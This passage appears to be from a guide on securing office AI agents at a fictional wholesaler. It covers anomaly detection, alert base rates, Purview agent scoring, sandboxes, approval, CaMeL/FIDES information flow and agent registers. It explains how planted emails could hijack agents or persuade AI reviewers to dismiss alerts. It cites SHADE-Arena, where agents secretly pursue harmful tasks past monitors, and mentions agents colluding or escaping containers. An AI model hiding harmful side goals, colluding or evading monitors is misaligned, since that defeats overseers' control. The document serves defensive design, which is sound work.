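The guide gives no formula for unusual activity, but a common measure is:

**z = (x − μ) / σ**

Here x is today's count, μ is the daily average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies from day to day. Owen opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If he opens 60 contracts on top of his usual 40 files one day, his z is 6, which almost any system would flag.

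His agent might open 600 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 250, because it compiles long reports on some days and does little on others. If it opens the same 60 contracts for him on top of an average day's files, its z-score is 0.24. A threshold low enough to catch that would also flag the agent on about 40% of ordinary days, assuming its daily counts follow a bell curve.

A different weakness of peer comparison is that it misses changes that affect all the agents alike. This avoids forty false alarms if a model update makes all forty agents check twice as many sources, but it also means that none of them stands out if the update makes them all include too much in their emails.

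### Signals that still help

Some signals tell Tarn nothing about an agent, while others work about as well as they do for people.

| Signal | What it can show about a person | What it can show about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation, demotion or poor review | A motive, or a deadline for taking data | Nothing about the agent, but something about the person directing it |
| Activity at odd hours | A break from routine | Nothing if the job runs on a schedule; more if the agent acts only on request and its user is on holiday |
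| Angry messages | A grievance | Very little, since the tone depends on instructions and on what the agent has read |
| Door badges and printing | Physical access or removal | Nothing in most cases |
| Amount of data opened | A departure from a fairly stable baseline | Little, unless the comparison is with similar tasks |
| A new recipient or website | A possible route out | The same |
| A planted instruction in the material read | Seldom relevant | An attack, perhaps before it succeeds |

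New recipients are probably the most useful of these signals at Tarn. The number of files Ruth's agent opens varies widely, but nearly everyone it emails is in the customer database, so a message to an unknown address would stand out. The signal would not catch an email telling the Bellwether about another hotel's discount, because the Bellwether is a regular customer. Any system that monitors behaviour without judging the content can't distinguish careless leaks of this kind from ordinary work.

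The triggering event can also come too late. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, Purview begins scoring an agent when it sets off a built-in trigger, for example by exfiltrating data. This may expose a theft that continues for days, but if the whole leak is one email, scoring starts after the data has gone.

### Whose name is in the log

When an agent works through Ruth's login, the log may record 640 files opened by Ruth, although she opened 40 and the agent opened 600. Monitoring software whose baseline predates the agent might flag her for possible data theft on the agent's first day. After a few weeks, 640 files a day would become her baseline, and if Ruth herself then copied 100 contracts, the increase would be hard to notice.

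Separate identities prevent this confusion. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report 2026, as summarised on the company's community site, recommends that each agent have its own identity, not an employee's, and a named human sponsor. Tarn would still need to link Owen's account to his agent's. Otherwise Owen's resignation would raise his risk score but not his agent's, even though the agent was summarising his customers' complaints.

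Even a log that correctly names the agent does not show why it acted. An entry might show that Ruth's agent sent the price spreadsheet to an outside address. Ruth may have asked for this, the model may have attached the wrong file, or the agent may have followed an instruction in a stranger's email. Tarn would need to question Ruth in the first case, change the agent's set-up in the second, and search the other 39 account managers' mailboxes for the same email in the third.

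To distinguish these cases, a record needs at least:

1. The request in the user's own words, with the time and the account that made it.
2. The agent's identity, the model version, and the standing instructions and stored notes in its context window.
3. Everything the tools returned before the action, with the source and author of each item.
4. The exact tool call, its result, and the name of anyone who approved it, along with what that person saw on the screen.
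5. A shared reference number that connects all of these, in a store that neither the user nor the agent can alter.

The third item is the easiest to leave out because a log of actions looks complete without it. But if the log shows only that the agent read message 8,214 and then sent the spreadsheet, and the attacker's message is no longer in the mailbox, nobody can check whether it contained an instruction. Stored notes also need a recorded source, in case one of them came from a planted instruction.

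With a full record, an investigator can rerun the task on a copy of the systems, with and without the suspicious email. If the agent sends the spreadsheet in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email almost certainly caused the difference. One run of each would prove much less, since a model can act differently on the same input. The investigator also needs the same model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. Asking the model why it acted is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be wrong.

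Few firms are likely to keep records this complete, since many cannot even audit every action their agents take. The records also contain copies of the firm's most sensitive data, so they need protection too.

### Twenty harmful actions among two million

Agents at a large company might take 2,000,000 actions a day, counting every search, file opened and message sent. Suppose 20 of these are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It sounds excellent. It would produce:

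- 20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts
- 1,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000 false alerts

Of about 2,019 alerts, 19 are real, or roughly one in 106. At ten minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take about 336 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. Staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start closing alerts without reading them carefully.

Even a perfect catch rate would add only one true alert. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but for half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 harmless actions to about one in 105,000.

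Grouping actions into sessions looks like an easy improvement. If each session contains 50 actions, the company has 40,000 sessions a day to judge instead of 2,000,000 actions. But if the software flags a session whenever it flags any action in it, a harmless session has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm:

**1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049**

That still produces about 1,950 false alerts. Requiring at least two flagged actions in a session cuts the number sharply, but how many real leaks are still caught depends on how the harmful actions are spread across sessions.

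| Rule | Where the 20 harmful actions are | Alerts a day | Harmful actions in flagged sessions or alerts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flag each action separately | Anywhere | 2,019 | 19 |
| Flag a session with one or more flagged actions | 20 different sessions | 1,970 | 19 |
| Flag a session with two or more flagged actions | 20 different sessions | 48 | 1 |
| Flag a session with two or more flagged actions | Four sessions, five in each | 51 | 20 |

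The two-flag rule works for detecting thefts that take several suspicious steps, but it misses nearly every leak that takes only one. The table's figures also depend on false alarms being independent. But an unusual, legitimate job such as the annual audit might set off several in one session, so the rule would raise more false alerts than the table shows.

A better approach is to judge the session as a whole, including whether its actions fit the request. Opening 60 contracts is normal if Ruth asked for a list of renewal dates and strange if she asked when some ovens would arrive. If a detector could do this with the original error rates, it would raise about 59 alerts a day, 19 of them real. Grouping the log entries does not establish that any detector can achieve those rates, which would have to be measured.

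A company can measure part of this itself. *Information security and compliance*, in its November 2026 round-up, recommends using alert classification to report on how well detection works. Investigators record what each alert turned out to be, which shows the share of false alarms but not the leaks that raised no alert. To estimate how often detection misses leaks, the company could have a test agent make 100 imitation leaks with invented data and count how many trigger an alert.

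### Purview's scores for agents

Microsoft has adapted its insider-risk software for agents. It announced indicators and behavioural analysis for them in November 2025 and began a preview that December. After several delays, it scheduled the general release for mid-June to the end of July 2026, and by 13 July its roadmap listed the release as launched worldwide. The version for US government clouds was still in development on that date, and Microsoft had postponed its release from July to October (Microsoft, 2026).

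The indicators cover risky prompts to an agent, sensitive information in its responses, access to sensitive SharePoint files, visits to risky websites, and the use of tools with sensitive information. Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies* also lists sharing content externally. The indicators mostly exclude personal signals. On an event page that Perina (2026) posted, a Microsoft employee explained that Purview compares such signals with the policy and with behavioural baselines, then combines them into a score and a risk level. A customer replied asking whether this was documented.

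These indicators are sensible to watch, but Ruth's agent reads price files and emails outsiders every day, so several of them would match its normal work. Tarn would have to set the thresholds high enough to avoid constant alerts.

Coverage depends on how the agent was built. According to Microsoft (2025), Purview automatically applies a "Risky Agents" policy to agents from Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, and raises an alert when an agent exceeds the policy's thresholds. Administrators can adjust or delete the policy. *Insider Risk Detection for Copilot Usage Patterns*, an independent guide by judeper, noted during the preview that the automatic policy left out Microsoft's ready-made agents, SharePoint agents and agents from other companies.

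Microsoft's "agent instances" need more attention because administrators have to add them to a policy, as they would a user. Microsoft warns in its training material that an instance outside any policy produces no risk signal even if it exfiltrates data: "Nothing distinguishes it from normal operation." The scoring also requires a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription, according to Tophhie Cloud Blog's *Microsoft Purview for agents* (2026).

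Purview's older indicators also have gaps. The one that counts serious DLP alerts covers email, SharePoint and OneDrive but not Teams, Copilot or employees' laptops. If Dev pastes customers' card numbers into Copilot and DLP raises an alert, the indicator doesn't count it.

The software described so far detects and reports. In October 2026, Microsoft announced tools that also intervene. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes continuously scoring each agent's risk and restricting its access as the score rises. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the system can block an agent's changes, require a person to step in or shut the agent down. Automatic intervention could stop a leak before anyone reads the alert. But it also acts on false alarms, so the detector in the earlier example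 would wrongly interrupt about 2,000 actions a day.

After Microsoft's November conference, *Information security and compliance* suggested that company boards track the new unified risk score for agents. Boards should interpret trends in that score carefully, because the same post warns that improved classifiers will change what Microsoft's policies match, so the average score could rise even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

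Other suppliers are doing the same. DTEX extended its monitoring platform to agents in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DTEX Expands AI Risk Management Platform to Secure Enterprise AI Agents* (2026). Neither company seems to have published how many harmful agent actions its software catches or how often it is wrong, so a buyer can't yet do the base-rate calculation with real numbers.

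### AI models that review other agents

Nobody can read two million actions a day, so suppliers increasingly use AI to review agents and sort alerts. Microsoft's triage agent categorises each insider-risk alert and summarises the findings and the user's circumstances. itelio's *Microsoft Purview* gives December 2026 as the planned general release date for these summaries in Defender, Microsoft's security console. Guardian agents go further by supervising other agents as they work and blocking actions that break the rules.

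An AI reviewer could make the earlier detector much more practical. If it dismissed 98% of the 2,000 false alerts and kept 90% of the 19 true ones, investigators would have about 57 alerts to read, 17 of them real. The company would miss about two leaks that the detector had caught, but its staff might read the remaining alerts carefully.

Research on this kind of review is encouraging, though it does not reproduce office conditions. In 2025, Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues built SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents carried out a complex task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Other models tried to distinguish the harmful runs from honest ones. The best reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one harmful run and one honest run, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious 87% of the time. That is far from good enough when one action in 100,000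 is harmful. Both agents and reviewers have improved since then. The agents were also instructed to do harm, so the result is weak evidence about careless leaks.

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they share the weaknesses of the agents they check. A reviewer that reads a whole session also reads any planted email in it, and that email could address the reviewer directly, for example by falsely stating that Tarn's security team has approved the transfer. Labelling the email as untrusted may not help, because the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied could affect a reviewer too.

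A reviewer adds less protection when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 30 of 1,000 planted emails fool Ruth's agent. A reviewer that misses 10% of attacks, independently of the agent, would let about three through. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might miss all 30, because the same wording could fool it too. A model from a different developer would probably do better, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same attacks.

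Tarn could also hide the retrieved text and show the reviewer only Ruth's request and the agent's tool calls. The stranger's email then can't reach the reviewer directly, although the agent might copy part of it into a tool call. But the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the Bellwether's email contained a good reason for an unusual action.

DTEX, which recommends guardian agents, accepts that they need governance too. A guardian agent that can close alerts is an obvious target. The summary of Microsoft's Digital Defense Report describes attackers who used a privileged cloud account to close and downgrade security alerts, and a planted instruction might get the agent to do the same without a stolen account. It would be safer to let the agent rank alerts and raise new ones but have a person decide which to close, or to have people check a random sample of the alerts it dismisses. If investigators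 checked 50 of the roughly 1,960 alerts dismissed each day, they would probably miss both real leaks among them, but they would soon notice if the agent began dismissing alerts in bulk.

### Monitoring agents also monitors staff

A good record of an agent's actions includes everything its user asked for. Ruth might ask her agent to find the sick-pay policy, draft a complaint about her manager or make an email sound less angry. An email log would show only the version she sent, but the record of her prompts shows the draft, her doubts about it and perhaps why she was upset.

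Microsoft's insider-risk software, Purview, already has optional indicators that search messages for signs of stress at work. Microsoft's examples include emotional outbursts, bullying and "failure to take criticism". These may occasionally precede sabotage, but they are common in people who would never steal anything. The base-rate problem applies here too. If one in 1,000 employees is planning a theft, an employee who shows a sign that makes theft ten times as likely still has a 99% chance of being innocent.

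Purview replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default and limits what each investigator can see. This reduces casual snooping but does not make the data anonymous. Anyone at Tarn who reads a prompt about the Bellwether's renewal will know it came from Ruth.

The law limits such monitoring, more tightly in Europe than in the United States. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a specific and lawful purpose, may collect only the personal data that purpose requires, and must tell staff. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to staff, the employer must assess the effects beforehand. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technology for monitoring their behaviour or performance. *Information security and compliance* advises firms to settle privacy questions with works councils early when extending DLP to all web traffic,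 and a complete record of prompts surely deserves the same treatment.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar record in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had read an engineer's private messages on a chat account he had opened for work, then dismissed him. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, because they had not established whether the company warned him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. The court did not forbid monitoring, but it held that the company's ban on personal use did not remove his right to a private life at work.

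US federal law generally gives employers more freedom to monitor their own systems. Some states add duties. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

Evidence on how monitoring affects staff comes mostly from studies of software that tracks performance. A 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that electronic monitoring increased stress, and found no evidence that it improved performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Security monitoring has a different purpose, so these results may not fully apply to it. But recording every prompt is among the more invasive kinds of monitoring, and employees who dislike it can install their own agent, as Dev did. *Information security and compliance* reports that Microsoft can now discover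 60 types of locally running agent, up from three, but an agent on Dev's own laptop at home would probably escape notice.

Tarn could reduce the intrusion without giving up the record. It could score agents on their tool calls alone, keep the prompts sealed until an alert justifies opening them, and require two people to approve each opening. It could also bar managers from using the prompts to judge performance. It is harder to decide how long to keep the prompts. Deleting them after 30 days would protect Ruth's privacy, but if Tarn discovered a leak on day 45, it might no longer be able to prove that she hadn't requested it.

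## Limiting what an agent can read, send and change

Monitoring can alert Tarn after a price list has reached the wrong hotel, but by then it is too late to prevent the disclosure. Preventive controls limit which data an agent can open, where it can send that data and what it can change. The best ones operate outside the model, as Nadella recommends.

### An identity for each agent

If Ruth's agent has its own account, Tarn can restrict the agent to 60 customers, or lock it out after a theft, without changing Ruth's access. Microsoft recommends that each agent have a named owner and a stated purpose. It also recommends that agents never share passwords or keys, because sharing makes it slow to cancel one agent's access and hard to tell which agent did what.

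These limits mostly add administrative work. If the owners of Tarn's forty agents spent 15 minutes twice a year checking each agent's permissions, the checks would take 20 hours a year.

The effective-rights rule still requires Tarn to check each user's rights as well as the agent's. Files that staff share with the agent need the same check, because Microsoft warns that the agent may later use them in replies to other people.

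Giving agents separate identities is becoming standard, though nobody seems to have measured how many losses this prevents. Microsoft is extending its Entra identities to agents built on platforms from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expects to finish in December 2026.

### Rights that end with the task

Suppose the Bellwether moves its billing office and Ruth asks her agent to update the address. The agent can normally read her customers' records but not change them. A permission service lets it edit the Bellwether's record for ten minutes, then withdraws the right. Microsoft recommends this pattern, in which the agent keeps one identity and a minimal permanent role, and any extra rights expire when the job ends. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends its system for granting temporary privileged access to cover AI agents.

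If the agent does 20 such jobs a week, it can edit records for 200 minutes. With permanent rights it could edit them for all 10,080 minutes of the week, about 50 times as long. Because the rights are temporary, a thief with a stolen token would usually be unable to change anything. The time limit protects much less against a planted instruction, because the agent is likely to read the instruction during the job, when it can edit. In that case, the other 11,999 records are safe only because the temporary right covers a single record.

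Narrow rights can make agents less useful, as Gupta and colleagues found when they divided a team's data among several agents. But those agents had to ask one another for facts they needed, whereas many of an ordinary agent's permissions are probably unnecessary. Tarn could record which permissions Ruth's agent uses for a month, then withdraw the rest. If the agent used 9 of its 30 tools, Ruth wouldn't miss the other 21 until an unusual job came up, such as covering for a colleague on holiday. She would then need a quick way to request more access. That access needs an end date, since Microsoft warns that temporary access without one becomes permanent in practice.

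### Approved tools and destinations

An allowlist names the tools an agent may use and the places it may send data. Software outside the model blocks everything else. For example, Tarn's mail connector could send only to the email addresses in the record of the customer Ruth asked about. A planted instruction to send prices to a stranger would then fail, even if the model followed it.

The agent must not be able to edit the list that restricts it. An agent that can update the Bellwether's billing address might also add a stranger's email address to the record, so Tarn should require a person to approve changes to email addresses.

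Data can also leave through approved destinations, as it did in both EchoLeak and the Salesforce case. Allowlist entries therefore need to be specific, and somebody has to review them. Microsoft also advises having each connected system check the agent's rights on every call, in case the host's check has failed.

An allowlist does nothing about another hotel's discount in an email to the Bellwether, because the Bellwether is an approved recipient.

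### Isolated execution

Some agents write and run their own code. If an employee runs one on a laptop, that code can normally open any file the employee can open and contact any website. In a sandbox, the operating system lets the agent reach only certain files and network addresses, which limits both data theft and destruction. For example, if the agent can access only the project folder, a faulty clean-up script could delete that folder but not the laptop's other files.

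Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, a developer kit for building environments meant to let agents work without the full authority of the user's session.

Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and its network traffic must pass through a program outside the sandbox that permits only approved sites. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out access keys it found on the computer, and without the file limit, it might alter the system and get round the network limit. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut requests for the user's permission by 84%. This is good evidence that the sandbox reduces interruptions, but it doesn't show how many attacks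 the sandbox stopped.

Sandboxes can fail too, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. They also do little to protect data that an agent needs for its job.

### Human approval

An agent's host can pause before an action, show it to a person and continue only if the person approves. This is most useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a competitor. Microsoft recommends extra approval for deleting data, exporting it and changing permissions.

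People may approve an agent's permission requests out of habit. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but people stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones.

Suppose Ruth's agent sends 10,000 emails a year and one in 2,000 contains a leak. At 20 seconds an email, approving them all would take her about 56 hours a year, with about 11 hours of checking between leaks. She would almost certainly miss some. If the host required her approval only for emails that quote a discount, carry an attachment or go to a new recipient, she might see 500 a year. She could spend a full minute on each in just over eight hours, but leaks in the other 9,500 emails would go out unchecked.

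The design of the request also matters. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, partly because the two browsers presented them differently. Ruth needs to see the recipient's address, the email's full text and the files its figures came from, because a request that said only "Send renewal email to the Bellwether?" would hide the mistake.

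Another answer is to let a model approve routine actions. In Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer it built for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That miss rate is high for actions as serious as deleting a customer database, though possibly lower than a tired person's. Neither Ruth's approval nor the model's would do much to stop Owen, who would approve his own agent's theft. Tarn would need a second person's approval for bulk exports.

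### An emergency stop

An emergency stop has to end the agent's current work, lock its account and cancel its tokens. If the stop only locks the account, the agent may continue on a token it already holds. For example, an agent running a faulty clean-up job might delete one customer record every two seconds. If somebody notices after five minutes, the agent will already have deleted 150 records. If its token then works for another 90 minutes, the agent can delete 2,700 more.

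Microsoft advises firms to rehearse disabling an agent, replacing its credentials and undoing its changes. The last step is easy to forget. If an agent is stopped halfway through merging duplicate records, only some hotels' records will have been merged, and someone has to work out which. Tarn also needs a way to stop all forty agents at once, in case an update from the supplier gives them the same fault, and staff need a way to answer customers while the agents are stopped.

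### Microsoft's October 2026 release

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that combine most of these measures and adjust them as an agent works. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, describes them as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a subscription for large organisations, and Project Perception, a security system built from AI agents. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, explained the reasoning in a separate post. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, summarises Gallot's view that models pursue results and some will reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents.

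Microsoft's controls first find the agents on employees' computers. An earlier preview supported only a few, starting with OpenClaw. The October release added 35 types, for a total of 60, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), discovery depends on activity the software observes, so it could miss an agent that an employee has installed but not yet used. Microsoft is also giving these agents their own identities.

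Each agent then gets a continuously updated risk score, which Microsoft calls Dynamic Agent Risk. The score is based on the agent's identity, the data it handles, the device it runs on, and its cloud and network activity. It rises when the agent's behaviour differs from what its user or organisation intended.

Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent as the score rises. If Ruth's agent read a planted instruction and began opening personnel files, the software could stop it from changing anything while still letting it read. The software could also limit the data and network addresses the agent can reach, end its temporary rights early, or hold important actions until a verified person approves them. At the highest scores, it could isolate the agent or shut it down, and Ruth would keep her own access throughout.

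Revoking an agent's write access before its read access makes sense for preventing the destruction of data, but it may do little to stop theft. The EchoLeak attack sent data out by loading an image, which many systems would count as reading.

Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the rights it needs for a task and withdraws them afterwards. Company-wide limits prevent the agent from having more authority than the person it works for. The agent can also run in an Execution Container. Riley reports that a hijacked agent can't switch off the monitoring because the monitoring runs outside the container, though this assumes the agent can't escape.

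Guardian Agents, a new group of agents in Project Perception, investigate when another agent's score changes. They can recommend containing that agent or contain it themselves. Security staff set the outcomes they want in "playbooks" and keep control of the policies and approval rules.

Much of the release was not ready when Microsoft announced it. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) found no release dates for four of the five main parts and cited a report that the risk controls were in private preview, open only to selected customers. Several parts progressed in November.

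| Part | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Discovery of local agents | Available on Windows and in preview on macOS (October) |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | In preview (17 November) |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | In private preview (October) |
| Dynamic Permissions | In preview (17 November) |
| Guardian Agents and playbooks | Announced without a date (October) |

The wider Perception system became generally available on 17 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). A more basic form of Conditional Access for agents is older. Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI for your Frontier Transformation* (2026) described it in March as an extension of the policies that already applied to users, and Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) said it would be added to E7 and Agent 365 subscriptions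 from July.

Independent evidence on Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions is very thin. In *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*, Bradley (2026) describes trying one part of it in a developer's test account on the morning it appeared. It did not support many types of resource. One group showed "Not applicable", and some applications showed "Unable to check". The page looked for excessive permissions but did not by itself show the full process of granting and withdrawing rights for a task. Bradley, who specialises in Microsoft's identity software, expected almost nobody to adopt it in that state.

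The preview also lets administrators name pairs of roles that one agent must not hold, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Each rule covers two roles on a single resource, so these rules don't seem to catch risky combinations of access across two systems, such as Tarn's margin spreadsheet and its customer database.

There seems to be no published test of how many leaks the October controls prevent or how often they interrupt honest work. Digital Matters puts E7 at $99 per user per month, so buying the controls through E7 would cost $594,000 a year for Tarn's 500 employees, although E7 would replace some subscriptions the firm already pays for. It would be cheaper to buy Agent 365 as an add-on, together with one of Microsoft's device-security products.

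Anthropic's sandbox is much simpler. It applies the same limits however the agent has behaved, so it needs no risk score and doesn't depend on detecting an attack in time. But it protects only one agent on one computer, and it can't show Tarn which other agents its staff are running. A small firm would probably get more from fixed limits like these than from a score that somebody has to tune. For a company with thousands of agents from many suppliers, finding them all may be the most valuable part of Microsoft's release.

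### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two", a simple test for when an agent needs supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

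An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as human approval, or start a new session with an empty context window. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers destruction, because its third property includes changing data.

Ruth's agent has all three properties whenever it answers a hotel's email. Tarn could remove the third by having the agent write drafts for Ruth to send. This would take her some time, but she still wouldn't have to search the orders or write the reply herself.

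Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent without private data can still do harm if it reads strangers' text and can change things. A Meta engineer replied that the second property covers any system that matters, even if it holds nothing private, and Meta changed "safe" to "lower risk". The clarified rule is sounder but harder to apply, because Tarn has to decide which systems matter.

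A more serious problem is that an agent with private data and a way to send it out can leak that data through an ordinary error, without reading anything from a stranger. Karthikeyan and colleagues make this criticism of Willison's conditions, and it also applies to Meta's rule, which lets an agent have both. An agent with both was behind the bad email to the Bellwether. Starting a new session may not help much either if the agent's memory carries a planted instruction into it.

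### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control allows an agent to have all three properties but restricts what it can do with particular data. Each piece of data has a label, and each destination has a clearance. In the simplest version, Tarn uses two labels, "ordinary" and "confidential", with "confidential" the stricter. The software applies two rules:

**label of a result = strictest label among its sources**

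**send only if the destination is cleared for that label**

Suppose the courier is cleared only for ordinary data, and Tarn's accounts office is cleared for both ordinary and confidential data. An order number is ordinary, and a hotel's credit limit is confidential.

| What the agent tries to send | Label | To the courier | To the accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order number | Ordinary | Allowed | Allowed |
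| The credit limit | Confidential | Blocked | Allowed |
| A summary that used both | Confidential | Blocked | Allowed |
| The order number, written after the model has read both | Confidential | Blocked | Allowed |

The last row is a false alarm. The message contains only an order number, but the software can't determine whether the credit limit influenced what the model wrote, so it counts everything in the context window as a source. The agent could avoid this by retrieving only the order number, or by having ordinary software send the number to the courier without showing the model the rest of the record.

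Two labels are not enough for Tarn's prices, because the Bellwether may see its own discount but not another hotel's. A label can list who may read the data. The Bellwether's discount would be readable by Tarn and the Bellwether, and a rival's by Tarn and the rival. Anything that used both would be readable only by Tarn, the one reader on both lists. The software would block the email that showed the Bellwether a rival's discount, a leak that permissions and approved-recipient checks do not stop.

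A second set of labels can mark data as trusted or untrusted. If a stranger's email has influenced the agent, the software can block the agent from sending money or deleting records, even if the software hasn't recognised the email as an attack.

### CaMeL, FIDES and their successors

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, which stops retrieved text from changing an agent's plan. If Ruth asked it to send the Bellwether the delivery date mentioned in the courier's latest email, it would work roughly like this:

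1. A model that sees only Ruth's request writes a short program: find the courier's latest email, extract the date, and send it to the Bellwether.
2. A second model, with no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks Tarn's policy before every tool call.

A stranger who faked the courier's email could supply a false date but couldn't add a step that sends out the price list. On the AgentDojo tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much input and output text, which adds to the cost. The proof covers only written policies, so discounts would be unprotected if nobody had written a rule about them.

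CaMeL is hard to use for jobs where the agent must read something before it can know the next step. If Ruth says "do whatever the hotel asks in this email", the first model can't plan the steps because they depend on an email it doesn't see.

FIDES, which Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft published two months later, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted or confidential data, FIDES can store it under a name without showing it to the main model. The main model can pass the stored item to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model answer a narrow question about the item, such as whether a message is a complaint, and receive only a yes or no. This limits how much untrusted or confidential data reaches the main model, so it can continue working. Fixed rules, which a persuasive email can't change, then check each important action.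 Storing data this way lets FIDES finish tasks that simpler label tracking would block, though its rules still prevent some that an unprotected agent could complete.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because almost everything on the screen may be untrusted. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues had a model write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it saw the screen. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add instructions, but they could alter the screen's contents to steer the agent into the wrong branch of its plan.

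AgentCrypt, the system from Karthikeyan and colleagues, enforces its labels with encryption. In one example, an assistant has to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but fetches the salary of another employee, Aaron, by mistake. Alice can't read it because the software has already encrypted the figure so that only Aaron's manager can open it. Agents that pass the message along can't read it either. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 invented scenarios, and privacy held in all 914.

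These results suggest that an agent can have firm limits and still do most of its work, at least in a laboratory. They don't show which system is best, because the tests differ. CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points would be reasonable if it protected customers' bank details, but a loss of 43% or more would make most office agents hardly worth having.

### Missing and wrong labels

All of these guarantees depend on correct labels. AgentCrypt needs a policy for every cell of a database, and its privacy guarantee covers only data that has a policy. At Tarn, the spreadsheet of every hotel's prices might have no label.

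The firm would have to choose how to treat unlabelled files. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 files that Ruth can open have no label, and 300 of those are confidential. If the software treats unlabelled files as ordinary, the agent can send out all 300. If it treats them as confidential, the agent can't send anything based on the 19,700 harmless ones. Staff would soon ask for exceptions, and somebody would start approving them by habit.

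Some labels are much easier to get right. The mail system already records which messages came from outside, so it can mark them all as untrusted without anybody reading them. The customer database stores the hotel each record belongs to. If a record has 20 fields, Tarn could set a rule for each field and let the software combine it with the hotel's name, so staff would make 20 decisions instead of 240,000. Old documents are harder to label, and Tarn could begin by keeping its agents out of any unlabelled folder. The price spreadsheet should be among the first files Tarn deals with, preferably by splitting it into one file for each hotel.

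## Who answers for an agent: ownership, standards and law

Somebody at Tarn has to split the price spreadsheet, decide which agents may read the new files, and notice when an agent's job changes. If nobody is responsible for an agent, its limits gradually stop matching its work, and after a leak staff may not know who is allowed to switch it off.

### One agent from request to retirement

Priya runs Tarn's customer service team. In March 2026 she asks for an agent to answer hotels' questions about late deliveries. The whole team will use it, so it gets its own identity instead of Priya's login. Before anyone builds it, she fills in an entry in the firm's register of agents:

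| Entry | Delivery agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell hotels when their orders will arrive |
| Owner and deputy | Priya, and her team leader Marcus |
| Can read | Order numbers, delivery dates and the courier's replies |
| Can send to | The hotel that asked, and the courier |
| Can change | Nothing |
| Model and memory | Supplier's name and model version; no memory |
| Next review | September, or before any change to this entry |

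In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies recommend keeping such a register, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not in it. Without that comparison, the register lists only the agents someone remembered to add. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports a survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents on their systems. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers. A company that sells agent security paid for it, but the problem is plausible in firms where any employee can build an agent.

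The agencies advise giving an agent more freedom in stages. For the first month, Tarn's delivery agent only drafts replies, and the team sends them. Then the agent starts sending them itself.

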